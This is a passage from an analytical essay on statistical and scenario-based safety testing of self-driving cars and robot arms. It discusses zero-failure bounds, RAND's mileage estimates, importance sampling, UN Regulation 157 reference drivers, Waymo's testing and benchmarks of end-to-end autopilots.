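Defenders of averages can accept all of this and still oppose a ban. In a comment on Koopman's article, one reader asks whether worse driving in a few rare situations is acceptable if there are many fewer deaths and injuries overall. If Waymo's cars stop running, some of their passengers will travel with human drivers instead. At the rates in Waymo's comparison, those trips would have about 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles.

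Suppose, using invented numbers, that a city's robotaxis drive 50,000 miles a week at school pick-up and drop-off times, and that people would drive all of those miles if the city banned robotaxis at those times. With the ban, the city should expect about six more injury crashes over a 40-week school year. If the robotaxis would have illegally passed 50 school buses that year, each pass would need a 12% chance of injuring a child to cancel out the benefit of avoiding those crashes. The figure drops to about 1% if the city treats a child hit by a car as ten times as bad as an average injury crash. Human drivers also illegally pass school buses, as five apparently did on 12 January, so the ban would not remove all of that danger.

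This is a good argument against grounding a whole fleet, but Austin had other options. As Koopman points out, Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Either would have kept most of the benefit. California's order is also narrow, since it leaves Waymo free to operate on ordinary streets, where the company provides more than half a million rides a week across its markets. In that respect the order resembles Sivak and Schoettle's provisional licence.

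The downside of the freeway ban is harder to estimate, because Waymo's published comparison doesn't establish that its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, and some passengers will take a slower Waymo trip along city streets.

Better data could settle much of this. For each required manoeuvre, Waymo could publish how often its cars met the situation, how often they failed and how close the nearest person was. Austin's bus cameras could provide a human comparison if somebody also counted the drivers who stopped. Waymo's freeway rides stopped in May, began to return in July and stopped again in November. Trip records from Waymo and its competitors could show how many passengers switched to human drivers each time the rides stopped. If Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses less often than people do, keeping them away at school times would probably cause more injuries than it prevents.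 If they do so ten times as often as people and most passengers would just travel an hour later, a restriction would protect children with little downside.

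## Can rare failures be bounded with the tests one can afford?

A clean test record puts a ceiling on how often a policy fails. Suppose each rollout has the same chance *p* of failure, independently of the others. The policy then completes *n* rollouts without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5% for some value of *p*, a tester who has just seen *n* flawless rollouts can rule out that value, and every higher one, with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to the permitted error α (here 0.05) and solving for *n* gives the zero-failure rule:

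*n* = ln α / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p* this is close to 3/*p*, so it takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 attempts.

| Flawless rollouts | Failure rate is below | Testing time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 50 minutes |
| 20 | 14% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 250 hours |
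| 29,956 | 0.01% | 104 days without a break |

According to Snyder and colleagues, researchers often have time for only 10 to 60 trials of a robot arm. Even if every trial succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 26% after 10 trials and 5% after 60.

The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound that the tests give. A perfect policy would produce twenty flawless rollouts, but a policy that fails one time in 50 would also do so about two times out of three. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) makes a similar point about larger tests. A car that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, which would give it the same record as a car that never fails.

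The rule can also reject good policies. To have a 90% chance of completing 299 rollouts without a failure, a policy must fail less than about once in 2,800, although passing only shows that it fails less than once in 100. A longer test can allow some failures. At most one failure in 473 rollouts, or two in 628, also shows a failure rate below 1%. But the tester has to choose the plan beforehand. Someone who plans 299 rollouts, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473 has a 7.6% chance, rather than 5%, of approving a policy that fails 1% of the time.

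### Draws from the conditions of use

The calculation assumes that every rollout is an independent draw from the conditions in which the robot will work, which is not true of a fixed test.

The dummy-hand test for the warehouse robot had 12 combinations of distance and speed, with five runs of each. If the result depended only on distance and speed, the four repeats of each combination would add nothing, and 60 flawless runs would put the failure rate below 22%, rather than below the 4.9% that the number of runs suggests. Even the 22% figure would require the tester to have drawn the 12 combinations at random from real reaches, but the tester chose them. If one real reach in ten comes over a shelf that hides the hand from the cameras, and the dummy always reaches from the side, the robot could pass all 60 runs and still fail on 10% of reaches at work.

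Testing self-driving cars has the same problem. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* points out that a developer can easily collect "low value" miles on empty roads, where no other traffic tests the car's driving.

To get a valid ceiling on the failure rate, a tester could film a month of work in several warehouses, pick 299 reaches at random and recreate each one with the dummy. The result would apply to those warehouses and to that version of the software. The fixed list is still useful for finding out whether the robot can perform the required manoeuvres at all, but it doesn't give a failure rate, however many times the tester repeats it.

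### 275 million miles without a death

The best-known use of the zero-failure rule is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. They calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of American drivers, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

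That is the easiest version of the question, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to estimate a failure rate to within 20%, and the distance needed to show that a car is better than people when it really is 20% better. For the second of these calculations, let *H* be the human rate and λ the car's true rate. The distance is:

*n* = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − λ))²

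The number 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of recognising a car that is safer. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so halving a small difference roughly quadruples the distance.

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than people's, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
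| Estimate a rate equal to people's to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car 20% better than people is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Crashes and injuries happen often enough to measure on the road. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported that the insurers' study found a clear difference with about 50 million Waymo miles. Deaths are so rare that Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale.

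Some engineers think the calculation assumes too small a fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, Jones asked why it assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but 100,000 cars on public roads would already be a product in service rather than a test before release. Estimating the death rate to within 20% also takes about 96 deaths, regardless of fleet size. In the same discussion, Strigini defended the report's conclusion and added that the inference assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same throughout.

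Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that Waymo's cars have driven 271 million driverless miles, almost exactly the distance in the RAND report. This doesn't complete the test, which requires no deaths and unchanged software, because Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries and cover many software versions. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also complain that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

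The distance needed to show that a car is safer than human drivers falls sharply if the car is much safer. By an exact calculation, a car with 80% fewer deaths per mile than the national average would have an 87% chance of showing that it is safer in a test that allows at most two deaths in about 580 million miles. Waymo's fleet could drive that far in under three years at the rate of over 4 million miles a week that the company reported earlier this year, though it is very unlikely to use one version of its software throughout.

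Other evidence can also shorten the road test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses a Bayesian method, in which the evaluator starts with a stated degree of confidence that the car is safe, based on evidence such as its design and earlier checks. In one comparison, this reduces the distance the car must drive without a death from 275 million miles to 69 million. Once people have died, however, the method is stricter than the others. After 43 deaths, it requires 10 to 20 times as many miles, because it does not fill gaps in the evaluator's knowledge with optimistic assumptions. The shorter distance is also justified only if the initial confidence is, so someone has to check the basis for that confidence.

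### Missed faults and false alarms in an all-must-pass test

The licence test by Liu and colleagues ran each of 723 cases three times and failed a car for any collision. Such a test can pass a car with a serious fault or fail one that is nearly perfect.

A car that collides one time in five in one particular case has a 51% chance (0.8³) of completing three runs of that case without a collision. A car that collides in one run in 1,000, whatever the case, has an 11% chance (0.999²¹⁶⁹) of completing all 2,169 runs without one. Running each case more often lowers the faulty car's chance of passing, but it also lowers the nearly perfect car's.

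| Runs of each case | Total runs | Chance of missing the one-in-five fault | Chance that the one-in-1,000 car passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,169 | 51% | 11% |
| 5 | 3,615 | 33% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 7,230 | 11% | 0.07% |
| 14 | 10,122 | 4.4% | 0.004% |

With three runs of each case, the rule therefore favours the car with a dangerous weakness in one situation, which is the kind of car a licence test is supposed to catch. An average would favour it too, because if it had no other faults, it would collide in only one run in 3,615 overall.

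A second round of testing reduces both errors. Suppose the tester runs each case 14 times, then repeats any case that produced a collision another 20 times and fails the car only if it collides at least twice in those 20 runs. The car with the one-in-five fault now passes about 11% of the time, and the one-in-1,000 car passes 99.8% of the time. The extra runs are easy to do in simulation. However, the regulator would have to defend licensing a car that had hit a simulated pedestrian once, which is easier if it has published the tolerated collision rate in advance.

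Autoware failed far too many cases for any reasonable rule to pass it, so none of this casts doubt on its result. The error rates matter for cars that are nearly good enough, which are the ones companies are most likely to submit.

### Making rare events common

An all-must-pass test can't measure how often a car will crash in ordinary traffic. Plain simulation can estimate that rate, but slowly. If *n* simulated trips contain *k* crashes, the estimated rate is *k*/*n*, with a typical relative error of about 1/√*k*. Reducing the error to 10% requires about 100 crashes, or about 100 million trips if one trip in a million ends in a crash.

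Importance sampling gets the same precision from far fewer trips by making dangerous situations more common in the tests and then correcting the estimate for the change. Suppose a car crashes only when another driver runs a red light while a parked van blocks the view. The two events are independent and each happens on one trip in 1,000, so they coincide on one trip in a million.

1. The tester changes the simulator so that each event happens on one trip in ten. They now coincide on one trip in 100.
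2. The tester runs 10,000 trips and sees about 100 crashes.
3. Each crash gets a weight, which is its real probability divided by its probability in the altered simulator. Here the weight is (0.001/0.1) × (0.001/0.1) = 0.0001.
4. The 100 crashes therefore count as 0.01 of a crash in 10,000 trips, or one in a million.

The relative error is again about 10%, but the tester has run 10,000 trips instead of 100 million. In general, if *P*(*x*) is the real probability of a trip *x* and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulator, the estimated crash rate is:

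(1/*n*) × the sum of *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the trips that end in a crash

The saving in the example is large because every crash has the same weight. Real crashes have many causes, and the tester can't make all of them more common. Suppose the same car also crashes on one trip in a million in calm traffic, with nobody else at fault, and the altered simulator makes such trips ten times rarer. The true crash rate is then two in a million. More than 99.9% of the time, 10,000 trips will include no calm-traffic crash, so the tester will report about one in a million with an apparent error of only 10%. If the trips do include one, its weight of 10 will make the estimate about 500 times too high.

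Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average out to the right answer over a huge number of tests. But the estimate from a single test can be far off if the simulator makes the wrong dangers common.

### The Driving Intelligence Test

Liu and colleagues used importance sampling for the second half of their assessment, the Driving Intelligence Test. The tested car drives laps of a simulated copy of the Mcity test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The other drivers behave like people, and they make mistakes because the simulator gives each of them a small chance of overlooking a car, a light or a sign for a while. At each moment, the simulator:

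1. considers the manoeuvres open to each nearby driver and multiplies the probability that a person would make each one by the probability that it would cause a crash with the tested car;
2. picks the driver with the highest total;
3. makes that driver's dangerous manoeuvres up to 3,000 times as likely, with a ceiling of 10% at junctions and 1% elsewhere;
4. lets everybody else drive normally, and records the weight needed to correct for the change.

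The team tested Autoware over about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. The rate for human drivers in Michigan is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, or one crash every 333,000 miles, so Autoware's estimated rate was about 1,000 times as high.

The two rates aren't fully comparable, because the simulation includes bumps at under 5 mph, while the human rate comes from Michigan crash records, and many light crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock estimate that the true number of crashes in the US is about twice the reported number. Even if the human rate were doubled, Autoware's would still be 500 times higher. The team also gave Autoware the true positions of everything around it instead of simulated camera and laser data, so the test left out crashes caused by a car failing to see something. The team excluded laps on which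 Autoware got stuck, too.

The estimate and the licence test both indicate that Autoware isn't ready for the road, but Autoware crashes too often to show that importance sampling was necessary. A car that crashes once every 332 miles on average has a 95% chance of crashing within 1,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic, and about 33,000 miles would be enough to estimate its crash rate to within 10%. The same precision would take 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. The method's value would be much clearer if the team tested a car about that safe and got the same crash rate from importance sampling as from tens of millions of ordinary simulated miles.

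The calculation is also limited because it identifies dangerous manoeuvres by modelling the tested car's responses on a human driver's. The simulator therefore makes situations that are dangerous for people more common. A crash caused by a peculiarity of the software while everyone else is driving well, like the calm-traffic crash in the example, may remain as rare as in ordinary traffic.

The laps did reveal faults that a fixed list of cases could easily miss, and these findings don't depend on the crash rate being accurate. When another car edged into a roundabout at one particular relative position, Autoware tried to plan a way round it and stopped permanently. The developers fixed this bug after the team reported it. Autoware also stopped on a green light in the middle of a junction because it predicted where other cars would go without accounting for their red light. In roundabouts,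 it kept going when it had right of way, even if another driver clearly wasn't going to yield.

### Are simulators accurate about rare failures?

Before adding Autoware, Liu and colleagues checked how often the simulated human drivers crashed. The rate was 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, within 3% of the real one. But they had set the drivers' chances of making mistakes using the same five years of Michigan crash data. The match shows that the adjustment worked, but not that the model can predict crashes it hasn't been fitted to. A better check would be to fit the model to one state and predict the crashes in another, or to predict what happens when a city replaces a junction with a roundabout.

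Even a perfect model of crashes between human drivers wouldn't be enough to predict how a robot car crashes. That also depends on what the car's sensors miss and how people behave around it, and records of human crashes have no data on either.

For robot arms, the most impressive match between predicted and real success rates comes from a world model, a video generator that predicts what a camera will see after the robot makes given movements. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took six policies that other researchers had run on real arms in the same 90 sessions. For each session, they gave the world model the first image and the policy's movements. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 then classified the robot's attempt in the generated video as a success or a failure. The predicted success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 2.4 percentage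 points, and their correlation was 0.983, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

This is very good evidence that the model can rank policies. It is much weaker evidence about rare failures, for several reasons:

- An average error of 2.4 points is 24 times the entire failure rate of a policy that fails once in 1,000. The model could confuse that policy with one that fails once in 40.
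- A policy that fails once in 1,000 has only a 9% chance of failing at all in 90 sessions, so there would usually be no rare failure to compare.
- Success rates can match even if the model is wrong about individual sessions. If a policy really fails in ten sessions and the model predicts failure in ten others, the two rates are identical.
- The model replayed recorded movements. In the tests with Google's Veo video model, the policy had to react to the generated images, so an error in one image could lead to a wrong movement in the next.

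World models also predict failures less accurately than successes, because most of their training videos show robots succeeding. Tu and colleagues compared their model with six others on 100 successful and 100 failed robot runs. They used a separate network to infer the robot's movements from each generated video, then measured how far these were from the movements the model was supposed to show. OSCAR, the best of the six others on this measure, had a 60% higher error on failed runs than on successful ones. Tu and colleagues think such models tend to generate videos that look like successes. A tester who relied on one of them would be too optimistic about the failed runs, which matter most.

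Their own model's error was only 2% higher on failures than on successes. Instead of filming new failures, they altered the movements in successful recordings, for example so that the gripper opened too early, and rewarded the model for videos that followed the altered movements and looked physically possible. The result suggests that developers can reduce the bias towards success. But it concerns ordinary failures, such as dropping a cup, and doesn't test whether the model can predict what happens when a robot arm hits a person's hand.

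Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, cite performance drops of up to 24–30% when policies move from simulation to real robots. They propose checking whether simulated and real robots follow similar paths and whether they succeed equally often. They also want to use the simulated success rate to estimate the probability that the real one exceeds a chosen threshold. This probability would be the most useful result for a licensing authority, but the team had not yet run the experiments needed to support it.

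One affordable check is to test real robots in conditions where failures are common. Suppose a simulator predicts that an arm will fail once in 1,000 attempts, always in dim light with shiny gloves. These conditions occur together in one attempt in 200, and the arm is predicted to fail in one in five of those attempts. If the prediction is right, 50 runs of the real arm in these conditions should produce about ten failures. If there are 25, the simulator underestimates how often the arm fails in these conditions, even if it predicts the overall success rate accurately. Video from the workplace can show whether the conditions occur together as often as predicted. The check can't find dangerous conditions that the simulator doesn't predict, so it works best alongside a search for failures and some randomly chosen real runs.

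### Stopping early on real robots

Testers who have to use real hardware can save time by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Sequential tests allow for the repeated looks at the results that this involves. The tester who extended a test from 299 rollouts to 473 ended up with too high an error rate because the usual statistical methods don't account for repeated looks.

The test by Snyder and colleagues, which compares two policies in pairs of rollouts, updates its evidence score *X* after each pair:

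new *X* = *X* × (1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score))

Rollout scores run from 0 to 1. The number ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each pair changes the evidence, and the tester must fix it before seeing that pair. If ξ is 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the evidence by 1.5, a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Starting from 1, eight wins without a loss bring the evidence to 25.6, above the threshold of 20. The threshold is 1/α, with α = 0.05, because evidence that doesn't tend to grow has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value.

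On existing data from more than 4,500 real rollouts and 2,000 simulated ones, the method needed up to 70% fewer rollouts than tests of fixed length and up to 50% fewer than the best sequential tests that record only success or failure. If the evidence hasn't reached 20 by the planned maximum, Snyder and colleagues conclude only that the test hasn't shown the new policy to be better, and the two policies may still differ.

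The saving is much less useful for rare failures, because two good policies nearly always tie. A tester who happened to choose the best possible ξ would need about 31 pairs of rollouts to distinguish a policy that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 50%. For failure rates of 0.1% and 1%, the same calculation gives about 700 pairs, or 1,400 rollouts. At five minutes per rollout, detecting this tenfold difference in failure rate would take almost 120 hours.

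The same kind of score can bound the failure rate of a single policy. To show that a policy fails less than 1% of the time, the tester starts the score at 1, multiplies it by 1.009 (0.999/0.99) after each success and by 0.1 after each failure, and stops when it reaches 20. A policy with no failures passes after 332 rollouts, compared with 299 under the zero-failure rule, but a policy that fails once can still pass after about 590. The chance of approving a policy that fails 1% of the time or more stays below 5%. For a licence test, the 33 extra rollouts seem worthwhile to avoid starting again after one unlucky failure.

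Neither method makes it practical to show a failure rate of one in 10,000 with staged rollouts. A factory can sometimes get the evidence from normal work if another safeguard makes the failure harmless. The maker of the warehouse robot claimed that its cameras miss one hand in 10,000, and that a light curtain stops the arm when they do. If people reach into each arm's path twice an hour, 100 robots encounter 30,000 hands in 150 hours, and the curtain records each hand that the cameras missed. Zero misses would support the claim about the cameras with 95% confidence for similar reaches. Testing the claim about the curtain in the same way would take about 30,000 camera misses, or some 300 million reaches.

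## How hard a scenario is it fair to require?

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a one-second reaction time covers 20 metres before it starts to brake. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking *a*, its stopping distance is:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

If the car brakes at 7 m/s², *d* is about 49 metres, so braking alone can't prevent a collision with an obstacle that appears closer than that. A tester who searches for the worst case without restriction can move the obstacle closer until no driver or robot could avoid it. If a car must pass every case, a test that includes this one would fail every car.

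Any limit on difficulty has to assume a speed, a reaction time and a braking strength. At 10 m/s the same car stops in 17 metres, so a driver who slows down beside parked vans can avoid many collisions that a faster driver can't. Liu and colleagues set their limit at the hardest braking in recorded human traffic. Others use a model of a careful driver, a calculation of whether a safe action exists, or the best result any system could achieve.

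### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision counts as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful" driver would have avoided it. The regulation includes two models of such a driver as guidance, and both respond only by braking.

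| | Emergency braker | Anticipating driver |
|---|---|---|
| Sees a cut-in as dangerous when | A collision is less than 2 seconds away | The gap is too short to stop comfortably if the other car brakes hard |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | Up to 7.6 m/s² | 4 m/s² if that is enough, otherwise up to 6 m/s² |

The two model drivers can behave very differently. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s cuts in ahead of one travelling at 20 m/s. The anticipating driver starts to brake gently if the gap is just over 50 metres or less, while the emergency braker detects no danger until the gap is down to 10 metres. The choice of model can therefore change which collisions count as preventable, and so can the description of the scenario. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compared the model drivers' results in recorded traffic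 and in simplified versions of the same scenarios, and found that the simplification affected the outcome.

"Foreseeable" needs a limit too. In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) propose one based on frequency. If a type of scenario occurs *n* times per hour of driving, and *P* is the share of occurrences within the range that the developer must handle, the regulator picks a threshold ε and widens the range until:

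*n* × (1 − *P*) = ε

For example, if cars cut in five times an hour and the threshold is once in 10,000 hours, the range must include all but one in 50,000 cut-ins. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would still meet ten of the excluded cut-ins every day.

De Gelder and Op den Camp also simulate each case many times with a driver whose response varies. A skilled driver might avoid a given collision in 70% of runs, so the regulator also has to decide how high that share must be before the collision counts as preventable.

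### Waymo's driver who never looks away

Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), who work for Waymo, acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that no such person exists, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road. The model driver responds sooner when a danger develops quickly:

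response time = *c* + *m* × the time the surprising event takes to unfold

Waymo fitted this line to data on human drivers and can make the standard stricter by lowering *c*. It uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles. Waymo also tests the model driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best result, although a person would have to pick one. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when someone else had started the conflict.

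The pass rule averages results within groups of scenarios but requires the software to pass in every group. Waymo sorts its scenarios into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other road user. In each group, its software must have no more collisions than the model driver and no more events with a high risk of serious injury. Avoiding cars that run red lights therefore can't make up for hitting pedestrians, but within a group, the software can offset a collision in one scenario by avoiding one in another.

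The team varies the model driver's response time to check that a group isn't full of trivial or hopeless scenarios. If the driver's failure rate in the group doesn't change by more than chance would explain, they collect more scenarios for that group.

Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 of these scenarios in simulation, and its software met the standard. Kusano and colleagues give no collision counts, so outsiders can't tell how narrowly the software passed. The team also reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on road tests, found 106 of kinds that the collection didn't cover, and added new scenarios as a result.

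Track tests of a Waymo car show why a fixed level of difficulty may not suit every machine. *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, describes putting the car through tests designed for driver-assistance systems. In one, a child dummy runs out from behind two parked cars. The car detected the dummy before it was hidden and slowed down early, so the emergency never arose. The testers had to add two more vehicles, block the view underneath them and edit the car's map to stop it slowing for a nearby junction. The car touched nothing in any run, even when another car cut in 3 metres ahead instead of the prescribed 7.5.

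These changes were reasonable for testing emergency braking, but they removed the cautious behaviour a pedestrian would want. So a regulator should also run the original version and give the car credit for slowing down early.

### Only cases with a way out

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025), Li, Sifakis and colleagues use only test cases in which they calculate that the tested car has a safe action available. They call this critical configuration testing, and it does not use a human reference.

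At a give-way junction, for example, they first measure the car's braking and acceleration. Suppose it is *x* metres from the junction and needs *B* metres to stop. Another car is *y* metres away on the main road, where the speed limit is *u*, and the tested car needs *T* seconds to clear the junction. Then:

- stopping is safe if *B* ≤ *x*;
- going first is safe if *uT* ≤ *y* and there is room to stop behind any vehicle beyond the junction.

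The hardest fair case for going first is the smallest *y* that meets the second condition. Li and colleagues test distances on both sides of this value because the autopilot has to switch from waiting to going first somewhere near it.

They tested InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive in Carla, a driving simulator. In these systems, a neural network turns sensor data into a planned path or directly into steering and braking. The manoeuvres were merging, changing lanes, crossing at a give-way sign and crossing at traffic lights, with five runs of each case. All four autopilots had serious faults:

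- InterFuser approached a main road at 4 m/s while another car was 7.5 metres from the merging point. With at least 40 metres of clear road ahead, it pulled out and the other car hit it in 64 of 65 runs.
- Starting from rest at a give-way sign, InterFuser needed the other car to be at least 24 metres away. It drove into the junction in every run when the other car was only 5 to 15 metres away.
- Three of the four stayed behind a stationary car even when they could have changed lanes safely.
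- LMDrive often turned right at junctions when its route went straight on, and sometimes ended up on the pavement.

The top speeds were only 14 to 23 km/h, so faster driving might reveal other faults. A second copy of the same autopilot drove the other moving car, and some crashes also reflect that copy's mistakes.

A licence test needs easy cases as well as the hardest fair ones. All four autopilots failed at least one case after passing a harder version of it, and some faults didn't show up in the hard cases at all. InterFuser and MILE did well when a light turned yellow just as they had to decide whether to stop, but a closer look showed that they passed partly by ignoring the lights and would also cross on red.

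### Second place with the most crashes

The Carla leaderboard scores the same autopilots on long drives through simulated traffic. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each incident: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that hits one pedestrian and finishes its route scores 50, the same as one that stops halfway with no incidents.

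Li and colleagues ran all four autopilots on four sets of leaderboard routes. The last column totals the crashes they counted in ordinary traffic that were the autopilot's fault.

| Autopilot | Town05 Long | Longest6 | NEAT | Langauto | Crashes it caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 57.6 | 55.8 | 79.5 | 76.9 | 14 |
| Transfuser | 49.1 | 51.2 | 76.1 | 73.7 | 37 |
| MILE | 10.0 | 19.3 | 65.9 | 57.0 | 14 |
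| LMDrive | 27.1 | 19.5 | 41.5 | 31.3 | 14 |

Transfuser came second on every set of routes but caused more than twice as many of these crashes as any other autopilot. LMDrive's count makes it look safer than it is, because it often completed less than half of its route. The leaderboard also penalises autopilots for crashes that other cars cause, which made up 25 of the 104 crashes in ordinary traffic.

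The leaderboard recorded no merging crashes for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive, while critical configuration testing produced crashes in merging or at give-way junctions for all four systems. However, the leaderboard also recorded LMDrive running up to 2.9 red lights per kilometre, which the critical cases had not directly revealed. Li and colleagues were comparing their own method with a rival, but they also report what their method missed, and their conclusion that developers need both kinds of test is convincing.

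Their treatment of unavoidable crashes is weaker. They consider it hard to avoid every leaderboard pedestrian who suddenly crosses the road, and on the Longest6 routes MILE crashed in 55 of 116 such cases. But InterFuser crashed in only four and Transfuser in two. Both have lower top speeds than MILE, so a slower car could probably have avoided most of these crashes.

### Regret, or the gap to the best possible result

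That comparison is an informal use of regret, a measure from decision theory. If *L*(*x*) is the tested system's loss in case *x*, and *L*\*(*x*) is the lowest loss that any system could achieve there, then:

regret(*x*) = *L*(*x*) − *L*\*(*x*)

Take the car at 20 m/s from the start of this section, and suppose the best possible car has the same brakes but reacts in 0.2 seconds. If the loss is the speed at which the car hits the obstacle, the results are:

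| Obstacle appears at | Tested car hits it at | Best car hits it at | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 20.0 m/s | 17.8 m/s | 2.2 m/s |
| 20 m | 20.0 m/s | 13.3 m/s | 6.7 m/s |
| 33 m | 14.8 m/s | No collision | 14.8 m/s |
| 45 m | 7.1 m/s | No collision | 7.1 m/s |
| 60 m | No collision | No collision | 0 |

A search for the highest loss would place the obstacle at 20 metres or less, where a collision is certain, while a search for the highest regret would place it at 33 metres, where a faster reaction would have prevented the collision entirely. Regret is also useful when a collision is unavoidable, because the car can still reduce its speed.

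Average regret over a fixed set of cases ranks systems exactly as average loss does, because the average of *L*\* is the same for every system. Using regret instead of loss matters only when the tester looks at individual cases or the worst case.

The practical difficulty is finding *L*\*. The reference has to work with the same information as the tested car. It would be unfair to compare a real car with a simulated one that slows down in advance because the simulator knows a child is about to run out. Testers can instead use the best result from several real systems. A better system might do better still, but if one of the systems avoided a collision under the same conditions, that proves the collision was avoidable.

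### Who sets the pass mark?

Small changes to a reference driver can make many more collisions count as unavoidable. If the regulator allowed a reaction time of 1.5 seconds instead of 1, the car at 20 m/s would need 59 metres to stop instead of 49, and hitting any obstacle that appeared between those distances would be excused. Waymo chooses its own *c* and doesn't publish the value. Proposed guidance under the UN's 2026 rules, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers use a reference driver, rules of behaviour or a combination. That flexibility makes sense for a safety case, but in a licence test the regulator should fix the numbers, as with the braking figure for warehouse robots.

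The case for matching a good human driver is that this standard is already demanding. A driver who is always sober and attentive would avoid many of today's crashes. A higher standard might exclude cars that would reduce injuries, an argument Waymo takes from RAND's study of early deployment. Regulators can also base a human standard on data, whereas "as safe as technically possible" changes with every new sensor.

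Bryan Reimer of MIT is among those who would demand much more. One good reason is that we excuse people for collisions they couldn't react to in time, but a machine may be able to react in time. The emergency braker in Regulation 157 needs about 55 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so if a stationary car comes into view 45 metres ahead, the braker hits the car at about 45 km/h. A machine with the same brakes and a total delay of 0.2 seconds would stop in about 36 metres, yet a purely human standard would pass a machine that hit the car at 45 km/h.

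The regulation is closer to the stricter view. Under it, systems are expected to prevent some collisions that the model driver can't, and they must avoid any collision that they can safely avoid without causing another.

Whether a stricter standard is fair depends largely on whether it would delay cars that would save lives. It probably wouldn't delay Waymo, but it could exclude a newcomer whose cars have only 30% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A regulator could therefore require a system to match an attentive human driver to get a licence, publish how far each system falls short of the best result in each case, and raise the minimum once several manufacturers can meet a higher one. Waymo says it tightens its own targets over time, so raising the standard gradually is workable at least inside one company.

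### Robots without a human yardstick

A warehouse robot has no obvious human reference, because no accident statistics exist for careful people with arms like its own. A different kind of limit can be based on the human body, such as the 140 newtons in Mensah and Kress-Gazit's stove tests.

A simple model turns a force limit into a speed limit. Treat the hand as a spring with stiffness *k*, and let *m*ₕ and *m*ᵣ be the moving masses of the hand and the robot. If they meet at a relative speed *v*, the peak force is:

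*F* = *v* × √(*k* × *m*ₕ*m*ᵣ / (*m*ₕ + *m*ᵣ))

Suppose the hand has a moving mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, and the arm has a moving mass of 10 kg. To keep the contact force below 140 newtons, the arm can move at up to 0.68 m/s when it touches a hand that is free to move. If the hand is against a table and can't move away, the limit falls to 0.16 m/s, even if the motors cut out on contact. The tester therefore has to include trapped hands as a separate scenario.

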